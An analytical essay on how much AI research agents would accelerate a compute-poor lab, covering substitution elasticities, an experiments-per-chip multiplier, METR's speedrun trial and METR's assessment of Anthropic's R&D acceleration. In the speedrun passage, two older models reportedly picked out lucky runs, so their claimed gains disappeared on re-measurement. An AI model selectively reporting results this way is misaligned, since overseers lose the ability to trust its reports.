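AI's own history covers a much wider range. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by something like eight orders of magnitude and research labor by perhaps three or four. If σ were far below 1, labor would have become so scarce relative to compute that extra chips were nearly worthless, and labs would have spent a falling share of their money on them. Instead, that share rose. I find this more persuasive than any of the regressions as evidence against a very low σ for raw compute. However, the number of frontier-sized experiments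 a lab can run, which is the measure in Whitfill and Wu's second model, has grown far less, so a strict bottleneck could still exist if small experiments don't suffice.

The borrowed estimates also leave out the quality of workers. They describe what happens when firms hire more people, but AI agents may also become smarter and faster. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Whitfill and Wu's data also don't distinguish better labor from worse.

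This is true, but raising ρ to allow for it risks counting the same advantage twice. An assessor can already count agents' speed in the labor multiplier, m, and their better choice of experiments as more research from each chip. An assessor who does so should not also raise ρ because agents are smart.

Forethought gives more weight to the maximum speedup that each value of ρ implies. It considers a maximum below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30, because abundant labor could get more research from the same chips in many ways. The first threshold rules out values of ρ below about −0.3, and the second corresponds to a ρ of −0.2. Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

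The researchers Forethought interviewed were less optimistic. They expected 900 times the labor to give a speedup of between 2-fold and 20-fold. If compute and labor are weighted equally, those speedups imply a ρ of about −1 and about −0.07, respectively. Forethought's preferred range for ρ gives speedups of roughly 10 to 30, so it fits only the upper part of what the interviewees expected. Their guesses can't settle the value of ρ, but they show that someone who knows the work can find a speedup well below 10 plausible.

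The objection Forethought ranks highest is that AI can improve by several routes, and compute is a bottleneck only if it limits all of them. A lab might make a lot of progress with better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, even if large experiments are out of reach. Labs would choose the route with the highest ρ. This is a good reason to expect a higher ρ as long as routes that need little compute remain, but nobody knows how much progress they allow.

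### The starting point matters as much as ρ

The ceilings in this argument all assume that labs' current compute share is 0.5. The CES formula allows other values.

Assuming equal shares for compute and labor can make the formula understate the gains from extra labor. A lab with today's chips and a single researcher who thinks at a tenth of normal speed would have an enormous surplus of chips, so its compute share would be close to zero. If we assume equal shares instead, with ρ at −0.4, the formula implies that no amount of extra labor could make this lab more than six times as productive. Real labs, which have the same chips and many faster researchers, are obviously far more productive than that.

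For leading labs, rough balance is a reasonable guess. They pay very high salaries for good researchers, and their researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input has run out of uses. But the guess affects the ceiling greatly:

| Compute share, s | Ceiling with ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling with ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | about 410 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

A reader who thinks a ceiling of 6 is too low for a leading lab can keep a ρ of −0.4 and lower s from 0.5 to 0.3, which raises the ceiling to 20. A recipient with few chips per researcher probably has a higher s than a leading lab, and at an s of 0.7, even Forethought's ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of about 6. Forethought judges such ceilings implausible for frontier labs, but that judgment doesn't apply to a lab that is already short of compute.

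### Exponents chosen by judgment

Redwood Research avoids ρ by using a Cobb-Douglas formula, with exponents of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute that it says are judgments. It considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order, and would use the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold. Even within that limit, the exponents matter a good deal. If labor quadruples, meaning that everyone works four times as fast and not that the lab adds staff, research output rises by a factor of 1.5 with a labor exponent of 0.3 and 2.6 with an exponent of 0.7.

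Other recent work uses different exponents. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) base the compute exponent on compute's share of research spending at leading labs. They guess that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75, and put the exponent at about 0.67. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast a lab should develop AI when safety research takes time, uses an illustrative exponent of 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The last column below assumes that the compute and labor exponents sum to 1.

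| Source | Compute exponent | Basis | Uplift from 4 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.29 to 0.44 | Regressions on vision models | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| Redwood Research | 0.45 (0.3 to 0.7) | Judgment | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.6) |
| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | 0.5 | Assumption | 2.0 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | Labs' spending | 1.6 (1.4 to 1.8) |

A Cobb-Douglas formula is convenient for a leading lab whose labor grows a few-fold. For a lab with few chips, using it rules out in advance the effect the assessor wants to measure, because scarcity doesn't change the uplift when σ is 1. The formula also implies that enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. With Redwood Research's exponents, a lab with a tenth of the chips could match the provider's original output with 6.6 times the labor. In the earlier example with a ρ of −0.4, even unlimited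 labor fell just short of that output.

None of this makes Redwood Research's numbers wrong for estimating the speedup at Anthropic, as they were meant to, but it does mean that 0.55 shouldn't go straight into a calculation for a recipient. An assessor can use 0.45 as the provider's compute share and then adjust it for the recipient's shortage with a ρ below zero.

### What newer work adds

More recent models mostly use an assumed elasticity instead of a measured one. The AI Futures Project's median setting for ρ between experiment compute and coding labor is about −0.155, or a σ of 0.87. The project treats skill in choosing experiments separately and says that many of its settings are intuitive guesses. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes experiment compute the only input to research in its main model.

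Economists writing in autumn 2026 still treat the question as open. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Whitfill and Wu, say only that experiment compute could hold back progress if the inputs are strong complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites the same study and leaves a full account of compute to future research.

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical analysis of existing data would add little. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers. This experiment would avoid most of the problems above, because the budgets would be independent of pay, hiring and the size of the latest model. It would still be hard to run at the frontier, where testing whether a single method scales can require a full training run.

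### A low, a middle and a high value

The available evidence supports values of ρ from −0.4 to 0, with −0.2 as the middle value. The table applies these values to the lab from the earlier example, which has a tenth as much compute per researcher as a provider whose s is 0.4.

| | ρ | σ | Lab's s | Uplift, 4 times the labor | Uplift, 20 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
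| Middle | −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.4 | about 28 |
| High | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 6.0 | none |

The choice of ρ matters more here than it did when every lab had the same compute share, because ρ also determines how much scarcity raises s. If agents quadruple labor, the uplift is about 50% larger with the high value of ρ than with the low value. If agents multiply labor by 20, the uplift is almost three times as large with the high value, so a precise estimate of ρ becomes more important as agents improve.

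The manufacturing estimate supports the low value, which is also well within the range of other economic estimates and close to what a middling guess from Forethought's interviews implies. A σ of 0.5 is possible, and would mean that quadrupling labor gives the lab an uplift of only about 1.1. But the only AI data that support a value that low come from Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, whose control is circular. The history of AI labs' spending also counts against 0.5, unless near-frontier experiments are indispensable. If a provider relies on 0.5 and turns out to be wrong, it will have given the recipient much more help than it intended.

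Several imperfect sources support values near the middle one. It is at the bottom of Forethought's preferred range and close to the AI Futures Project's setting. Whitfill and Wu's estimate with different compute prices, 0.89, is a little higher. With equal shares, the middle value also implies that 900 times the labor would make research about 10 times as fast, which is within the range the interviewed researchers expected. These sources' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters read one another's work and some draw on the same researchers' guesses.

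The high value is based on Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, the long-run behavior of economies, and Redwood Research's judgment that AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a formula with a hard ceiling. Whitfill and Wu's raw estimate and Jerbashian's result would support a value above 1. But any σ above 1 implies that a lab with no chips could still do research, and such a lab couldn't have found the faults that appeared only when Moonshot scaled up Muon. A provider that mainly fears speeding up the recipient should use the high value to test whether it could accept the agreement, and the middle value for its best estimate.

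## How agents get more research out of each chip

The calculations so far count agents only as extra labor. But if careful planning lets one experiment settle a question that used to take two, the lab has in effect doubled its experiment compute without buying a chip. Call this factor e, the experiments-per-chip multiplier. It multiplies K in the production function, so the uplift formula becomes

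U = [s·e^ρ + (1−s)·m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With unlimited labor, U approaches e × s^(1/ρ), so the ceiling rises in proportion to e. With ρ at −0.4, the poorer lab in the earlier example had a ceiling of 3.2, which would rise to 6.4 if its agents also doubled the yield of its chips. When σ is below 1, a lab with few chips per researcher has a high s, so it gains more from a rise in e than the provider would.

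### Faster code and fuller machines

A chip spends much of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips. Engineers shorten the wait by rewriting kernels, the short programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. This work suits agents because a computer can time each version automatically, and a rewrite that leaves the mathematics unchanged can be tested without a long training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 methods behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine of them took negligible computation to develop, though such methods can require many chips for a short time.

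The clearest measurements come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average. Google DeepMind said this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% speedup removes about 19% of a kernel's running time, so this kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5%, so an agent has to improve many kernels to make a large difference.

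Better code can't push a chip past its rated speed. The chip-hour estimates for Moonlight and Kimi K2 assume that chips reach a little under 30% of that speed, so perfect code could make such runs at most about three and a half times as fast. The real limit is well below that because data has to move between chips.

People have found larger savings by changing what the chips have to compute. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) attributes the Chinese lab DeepSeek's low training cost to designing the model and its software around the 2,048 chips it used, which were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Some outsiders doubt DeepSeek's figures, but the elevenfold gap roughly matches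 the difference between the designs, since DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each word-piece and Llama uses 405 billion.

DeepSeek's staff did this before agents could do much research, so the example shows how much compute skilled engineers can save, not how much agents can. It is also a reason not to assume that a lab with few chips wastes them, since a lab that has had to economize for years has less waste left for agents to find.

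Agents can also use chips that would otherwise sit idle, by having experiments ready to run overnight and fitting small jobs around large ones. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Large, well-run labs probably have little idle time to recover. In the leading lab that *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes, the chips run one team's experiments while another team writes code. A lab with only two or three teams can't fill idle time so easily. If its chips are busy 80% of the time, using the other 20% would raise their output by 25%.

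### Wasting fewer runs

Bugs waste compute when a run finishes normally but doesn't test what the researcher intended. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, contributors must reach a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s. In an April review of the contest, METR (2026) describes how an agent system called Station found such a bug in the compiled code, which had been silently ignoring one of its settings. People had missed the bug for months, and any run meant to test that setting in the meantime was wasted.

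Agents can read all the code before a run and test it on a tiny model, which takes almost no compute. This can save at most the compute that would go into ruined runs. If bugs ruin a fifth of a lab's experiments, removing every bug is equivalent to having 25% more compute. Labs don't publish how many of their experiments bugs ruin. Some faults appear only at scale. Muon's two problems came from numbers that grew too large as Moonshot scaled up, and reading the code would probably not have revealed either.

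Stopping bad runs early could save more compute. Suppose 60% of a lab's experiments fail, and an agent can recognize each failure once the run has used half of its planned compute. Stopping those runs at that point would save 30% of the lab's compute, enough to run 43% more experiments. Forethought lists early stopping among the things a lab could do with abundant labor but doesn't measure the savings, and no one seems to have measured them for agents.

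The 43% estimate is also optimistic. Labs already use simple automatic rules to stop bad runs, so only the improvement over those rules counts. Some good methods also start slowly. A new schedule for lowering the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is, may perform worse for most of a run and pull ahead only at the end. An agent that stops every run that is behind at the halfway point would discard such methods.

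### Coding labor and research taste

Most of these savings depend on coding skill. Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The AI Futures Project keeps the two apart in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In its model, coding labor and compute jointly produce experiments, and taste determines how much each experiment is worth:

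X = [α·K^(ζρ) + (1−α)·L^(λρ)]^(1/ρ)

R = T × X

X is experiment throughput, L is coding labor alone, T is the lab's average taste, and R is research effort. The default settings are about 0.5 for λ (lambda), 0.65 for ζ (zeta) and −0.155 for ρ. The project updated the model in mid-2026, but none of the changes it listed affects these two equations.

The exponents λ and ζ add diminishing returns that the simpler formula lacks. With λ at 0.5, four times as many coders provide only twice the labor, because people or agents working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With ζ at 0.65, a lab with a tenth of a larger lab's chips can reach 22% of its throughput when both have unlimited coders, compared with only 10% in the simpler formula. A shortage of chips therefore reduces throughput less in this model.

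Taste is outside the brackets, so doubling T doubles R however few chips the lab has. Compute limits the gains from better coding, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that further coding improvements matter less and less as a lab runs into that limit. In their earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly guessed that making coding about 100 times as fast would make algorithmic progress only about five times as fast. They guessed that progress would be 25 times as fast with agents that also match the best human researchers in everything else, which suggests a further fivefold gain from skills other than coding.

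That is close to the sixfold gain that eight AI researchers, in the survey Forethought cites, expected if a whole lab matched its best researcher. Their guess covers everything that makes a researcher good, including coding. For taste alone, the AI Futures Project at first assumed that a one-in-a-thousand researcher is 3.7 times as good as the median. One of its developers has since raised that to 4. These numbers are similar, but they are all guesses by a handful of forecasters and researchers.

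A real lab would probably gain less than sixfold from agents as good as its best researcher. The survey question assumes a lab where everyone is average, but real labs already let their best people choose the most expensive experiments. Agents with equally good taste would mostly improve the small choices that nobody senior has time to review.

Researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that taste goes out of date as methods change. A lab with few chips sees fewer results, so its researchers may acquire taste more slowly. If the provider trained its agents on the results of its own experiments, access to those agents could give the recipient judgment that it lacked the compute to develop itself.

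### How agents spent a large compute budget

The NanoGPT speedrun directly tests how well agents choose experiments. In July 2026, METR (2026) had six models try to improve a version of the code that trained in about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, which METR considers equal to one or two human contributions. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also seemed to make progress, but they had picked out lucky runs, and their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

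The agents used a lot of compute to get these results. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, largely by adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the best models' ideas were good enough to accept, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models.

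The human contributors were much more economical. METR interviewed two who had together set 25 records and had each spent a total of $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. They mostly tried ideas on a single chip and used a full machine only for final tests. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

That works out at about $280 of compute per human record. An agent that spent its whole budget used between $3,500 and $9,000 of compute for each comparable contribution, at least ten times as much. The agents' e was therefore well below 1 on this task.

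METR partly blames the setup, because the agents always had 32 chips available and little reason to economize. Newer models may also make better research choices. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste with checkable answers. But the trial shows that an agent can code well and still waste compute. A lab can limit this waste by giving agents small compute budgets and having people approve larger runs, so 1 is a reasonable floor for e in practice.

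METR's data on the human contributors are more encouraging for a lab that is behind. Inventing a new improvement took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as copying one from elsewhere, though this figure rests partly on an AI judge's estimates, which METR considers speculative. By March 2026, 77 records had made training 31 times as fast. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 of this speedup to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and only 1.6 to ideas that originated in the contest. Agents that know the published research could find many improvements for a lagging lab without a long search, though the lab would still need to test them.

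### Whether small experiments are enough

A lab with few chips depends on learning from small training runs. The usual method is to train models of several small sizes, fit a curve to their results, and extrapolate it to the size the lab cares about. The better this works, the more such a lab can gain from additional research labor.

Barnett provides the best evidence that researchers can develop new methods with small runs. The catalog estimates the computation and hardware behind the paper that introduced each of the 36 methods. About half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, the hardware the speedrun uses. One of the methods is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. All the experiments in its original paper used about 4×10^19 operations, which a single H100 could do in roughly 40 hours. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are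 unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that existing export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

That conclusion is too strong for a recipient, because the catalog leaves out much of the computation that research takes. It counts the experiments in published papers but not the failed attempts, the earlier work they built on, or most of the later tests that showed a method still worked in large models. If Muon were counted this way, the total would include the first tests on small models but nothing Moonshot did to make it work at scale. Among methods that took a meaningful amount of computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median new method in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Some of these experiments were probably larger than they had to be, though, since researchers with plenty of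 chips had little reason to keep them small.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence on the other side. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute.

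Their results, extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, imply that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the Transformer, and the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text. At 10^16 operations, which an H100 can perform in less than a minute, the gain may have been only about 20-fold. Algorithmic efficiency would have improved by about 30% a year for a lab that stayed at that scale, but roughly doubled every year for one that grew with the frontier.

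Forethought points out that near-frontier experiments became scarcer for a decade without halting progress. The best reply is that most of the measured progress may have come from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale. If so, that decade is weak evidence about a lab whose runs stay the same size.

Epoch AI points out a weakness in the reply, which extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, partly because models improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew. Preparing better data takes a lot of labor, so if Epoch AI is right, agents could help a lab with few chips more than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

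Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in small tests. The Transformer, however, already did well in their own experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. It was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at one accuracy level and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, so a lab with few chips could have seen both the advantage and the trend. But the earlier scaling rule that Chinchilla replaced was wrong partly because researchers had derived it from models that were too small. Correcting the mistake improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute.

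Small runs can find many good ideas, but a lab needs some large ones to avoid mistakes that waste a lot of compute. Agents can reduce the number of large runs by sending only the best candidates forward, but they can't shrink a run and still learn what happens at full size. This limits e, the factor by which agents multiply the research a lab gets from each unit of compute. If half of a lab's experiment compute goes to unavoidable large confirming runs, and agents triple the research it gets from the other half, the same research takes two thirds of the compute and e is 1.5. Even if the small tests needed no compute, e would be only 2.

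### A range for the multiplier

Nobody has measured e for a whole lab, so the values in the table are rough guesses. They assume a lab with competent but not exceptional engineers and access to the best agents of late 2026. The table combines small-scale testing and the choice of experiments into one item because both depend on research taste.

| Source of the saving | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
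|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster low-level code | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.3 | AlphaEvolve's 1% from one kernel; judgment about the rest |
| Fuller use of idle chips | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | AlphaEvolve's 0.7% at Google; more idle time at a small lab |
| Fewer bugs | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Judgment |
| Earlier stopping | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Judgment |
| Better choice and size of experiments | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | METR's trial; researchers' guesses about taste |
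| All multiplied together | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.9 | |
| After allowing for overlap | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | |

The savings overlap, because an agent can't save compute by stopping a run early if it never started that run. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect among improvements to models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the improvements gave 7.9-fold, about two thirds as much on a logarithmic scale. The last row applies the same discount, but only as a rough guide, because the discount comes from a different kind of improvement.

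Rounded, this gives an e of 1.1, 1.5 or 3. The range excludes savings from better training algorithms that the lab discovers, because those accumulate over time. It includes taste in choosing experiments, so an assessor who uses it should count only coding and other routine research work in m. If agents come to choose experiments much better than the best people do, 3 will be too low.

The next table applies the range to the lab from the earlier example, which has a tenth of the provider's compute per researcher and agents that quadruple its labor.

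| ρ | e = 1 | e = 1.1 | e = 1.5 | e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

With ρ at −0.4, raising e from 1 to 3 more than doubles the uplift. The uplifts in the different rows also get closer together as e rises, because labor and effective compute grow by more similar amounts, so how well one can replace the other matters less. If agents can triple the yield of each chip, the dispute about elasticity hardly affects the uplift for this lab.

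An assessor may also be able to use a lab's own records to narrow the range for e, which is much harder to do for ρ. The useful figures are the share of time the lab's chips sit idle, the share of experiments it discards because of bugs, and the share of its compute used for large confirming runs.

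## What a lab with its own frontier agents shows

Labs rarely let outsiders see such records, but Anthropic did in 2026. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published in November and probably comes closer than any earlier work to measuring what frontier agents do for a whole lab.

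Anthropic has far more compute than most labs that would be given access to research agents, and it can get more. We can therefore infer little about those labs from Anthropic's results until we separate the effect of the agents from the effect of extra chips.

### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks. It drew on about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

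The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks varies give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also exaggerate the later rise.

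The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a benchmark can grade. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa reports that the company publicly put the speedup below 2 in August, while in the private version of the same document it gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's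 Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What caused it, and what Anthropic redacted

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to roughly 1.7, rather than 1.9. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. The 80% is therefore an informed opinion, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR called it substantially uncertain.

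*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment considered experiment compute, among other things, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This seems to be evidence against the idea that scarce compute limits what agents can do, at least for a company that can get more chips when it runs short. A lab with the same agents but a fixed stock of chips could reach the limit quickly.

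Nobody outside can check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

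Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The check might have given outsiders some idea of how much compute went into capabilities research, the number missing from the dispute over METR's 80% figure.

There are still some reasons to trust the conclusions. METR controlled its own methods and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It's unclear how that would affect what Anthropic chose to redact, since investors may like rapid progress and regulators may not.

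### From faster staff to faster progress

A doubling of progress is small compared with the gains Anthropic's staff report in their own work. In a March 2026 survey, their median estimate was that AI had raised their output fourfold. By October, their average answer in informal emoji polls was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

Such reports are weak evidence of the labor multiplier, m. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. People also misjudge their own speed. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR trial in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little experience with AI tools, so Anthropic's staff may be better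 judges, but the developers overestimated AI's help by a wide margin.

Controlled tests give smaller numbers, but they address a narrower question. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because the test compares two models, the gain over working without AI must be larger. The speedup counts only active human time, so it measures labor and excludes time spent waiting for chips.

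Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by using the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas formula combining coding and other work gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Treating the two kinds of work as complements or substitutes hardly changes the result. The estimate falls if AI writes longer code for the same job. If the code is 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from the 2025 trial, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold and the researcher's uplift is around 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

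None of these figures is an estimate of overall progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of the fourfold survey, explained the difference in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). At the start of April he guessed that AI tools were as useful to OpenAI and Anthropic as having their people do engineering 1.6 times as fast, but that overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. His figures allow a rough reconstruction of how the gain shrinks:

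1. Engineering is only part of research labor. Later in April, Greenblatt put the speedup at 1.75 for engineering and 1.55 for all labor. In the same proportion, 1.6 for engineering is about 1.45 for all labor.
2. Labor is only one input to research. With an exponent of 0.55 and no extra compute, 1.45 times the labor gives about 1.23 times the research output.
3. Better algorithms are only part of progress. If they account for 60% to 80% of it and the rest continues at its usual rate, overall progress is 1.14 to 1.18 times as fast.

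The next table applies the last two steps to the estimates of m, using Redwood Research's exponent and its assumption that algorithms account for two thirds of progress.

| Source of the estimate | Labor multiplier | Research output | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, April | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, July | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff survey, March | 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

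By the same conversion, progress 1.7 times as fast would take about 3.7 times the labor. So if the October polls measured m correctly, progress at Anthropic should have been much faster than METR found.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the polls may be about right. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, starts from a doubling of overall progress and infers that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labor and compute matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, which is four to nine times. A lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs more and more labor to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the multiplier has to be around 10, close to the 12 that staff reported.

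The extra effect is real, but its size is a guess. The poll and the calculation agree, but both are rough, so their agreement is weak evidence. The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than usual. If it grew faster, less labor would be enough.

### Forecasts that were too low

The assessment surprised forecasters who had used models like the one in this report. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speedup this year. Less than three months before the assessment, the most aggressive model-based prediction by forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup from AI by November.

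In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the project's forecasts within days. They all now expect an AI that could replace a lab's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They looked for the mistake in their model but reached no strong conclusion.

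The reason for the forecasters' mistake matters more than its size for judging what a recipient would gain. The agents may have added more labor than the forecasters thought, compute may be less of a constraint than the model's ρ of about −0.155 implies, or Anthropic may have put more compute into experiments than the forecasters assumed. Either of the first two explanations would mean that a recipient also gains more than expected, but the third would not, because a recipient doesn't get Anthropic's chips. The mistake also makes the AI Futures Project's model weaker support for a ρ near −0.2, though it doesn't show whether that estimate should be higher or lower.

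### Tadepalli's case that compute did much of the work

Tadepalli (2026) argues for the third explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a lab can keep its training compute on trend and still run many more experiments. Tadepalli thinks a lab would do this if its researchers had become much more productive.

The argument uses Redwood Research's Cobb-Douglas formula. Suppose agents make labor k times as productive.

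1. Each extra chip now yields more research than before, so the lab wants more chips.
2. In this formula, the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of labor to compute. If chips cost the same however many the lab uses, it adds them until the old ratio returns, which means k times the compute.
3. Research output rises by k^0.55 × k^0.45, which is k.
4. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of that gain and compute 45%.

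METR credits 80% of the acceleration to AI and the remaining 20% to other causes. Applying the split to the 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI labor and 36% to compute.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Anthropic added chips because agents had made them more useful, AI caused the purchase, and METR could reasonably count the result under AI. Tadepalli is asking instead how much of the gain would have been missing if Anthropic had been unable to add the chips, which is the recipient's situation. For the same reason, Tadepalli concludes that the finding favors rules that restrict R&D compute.

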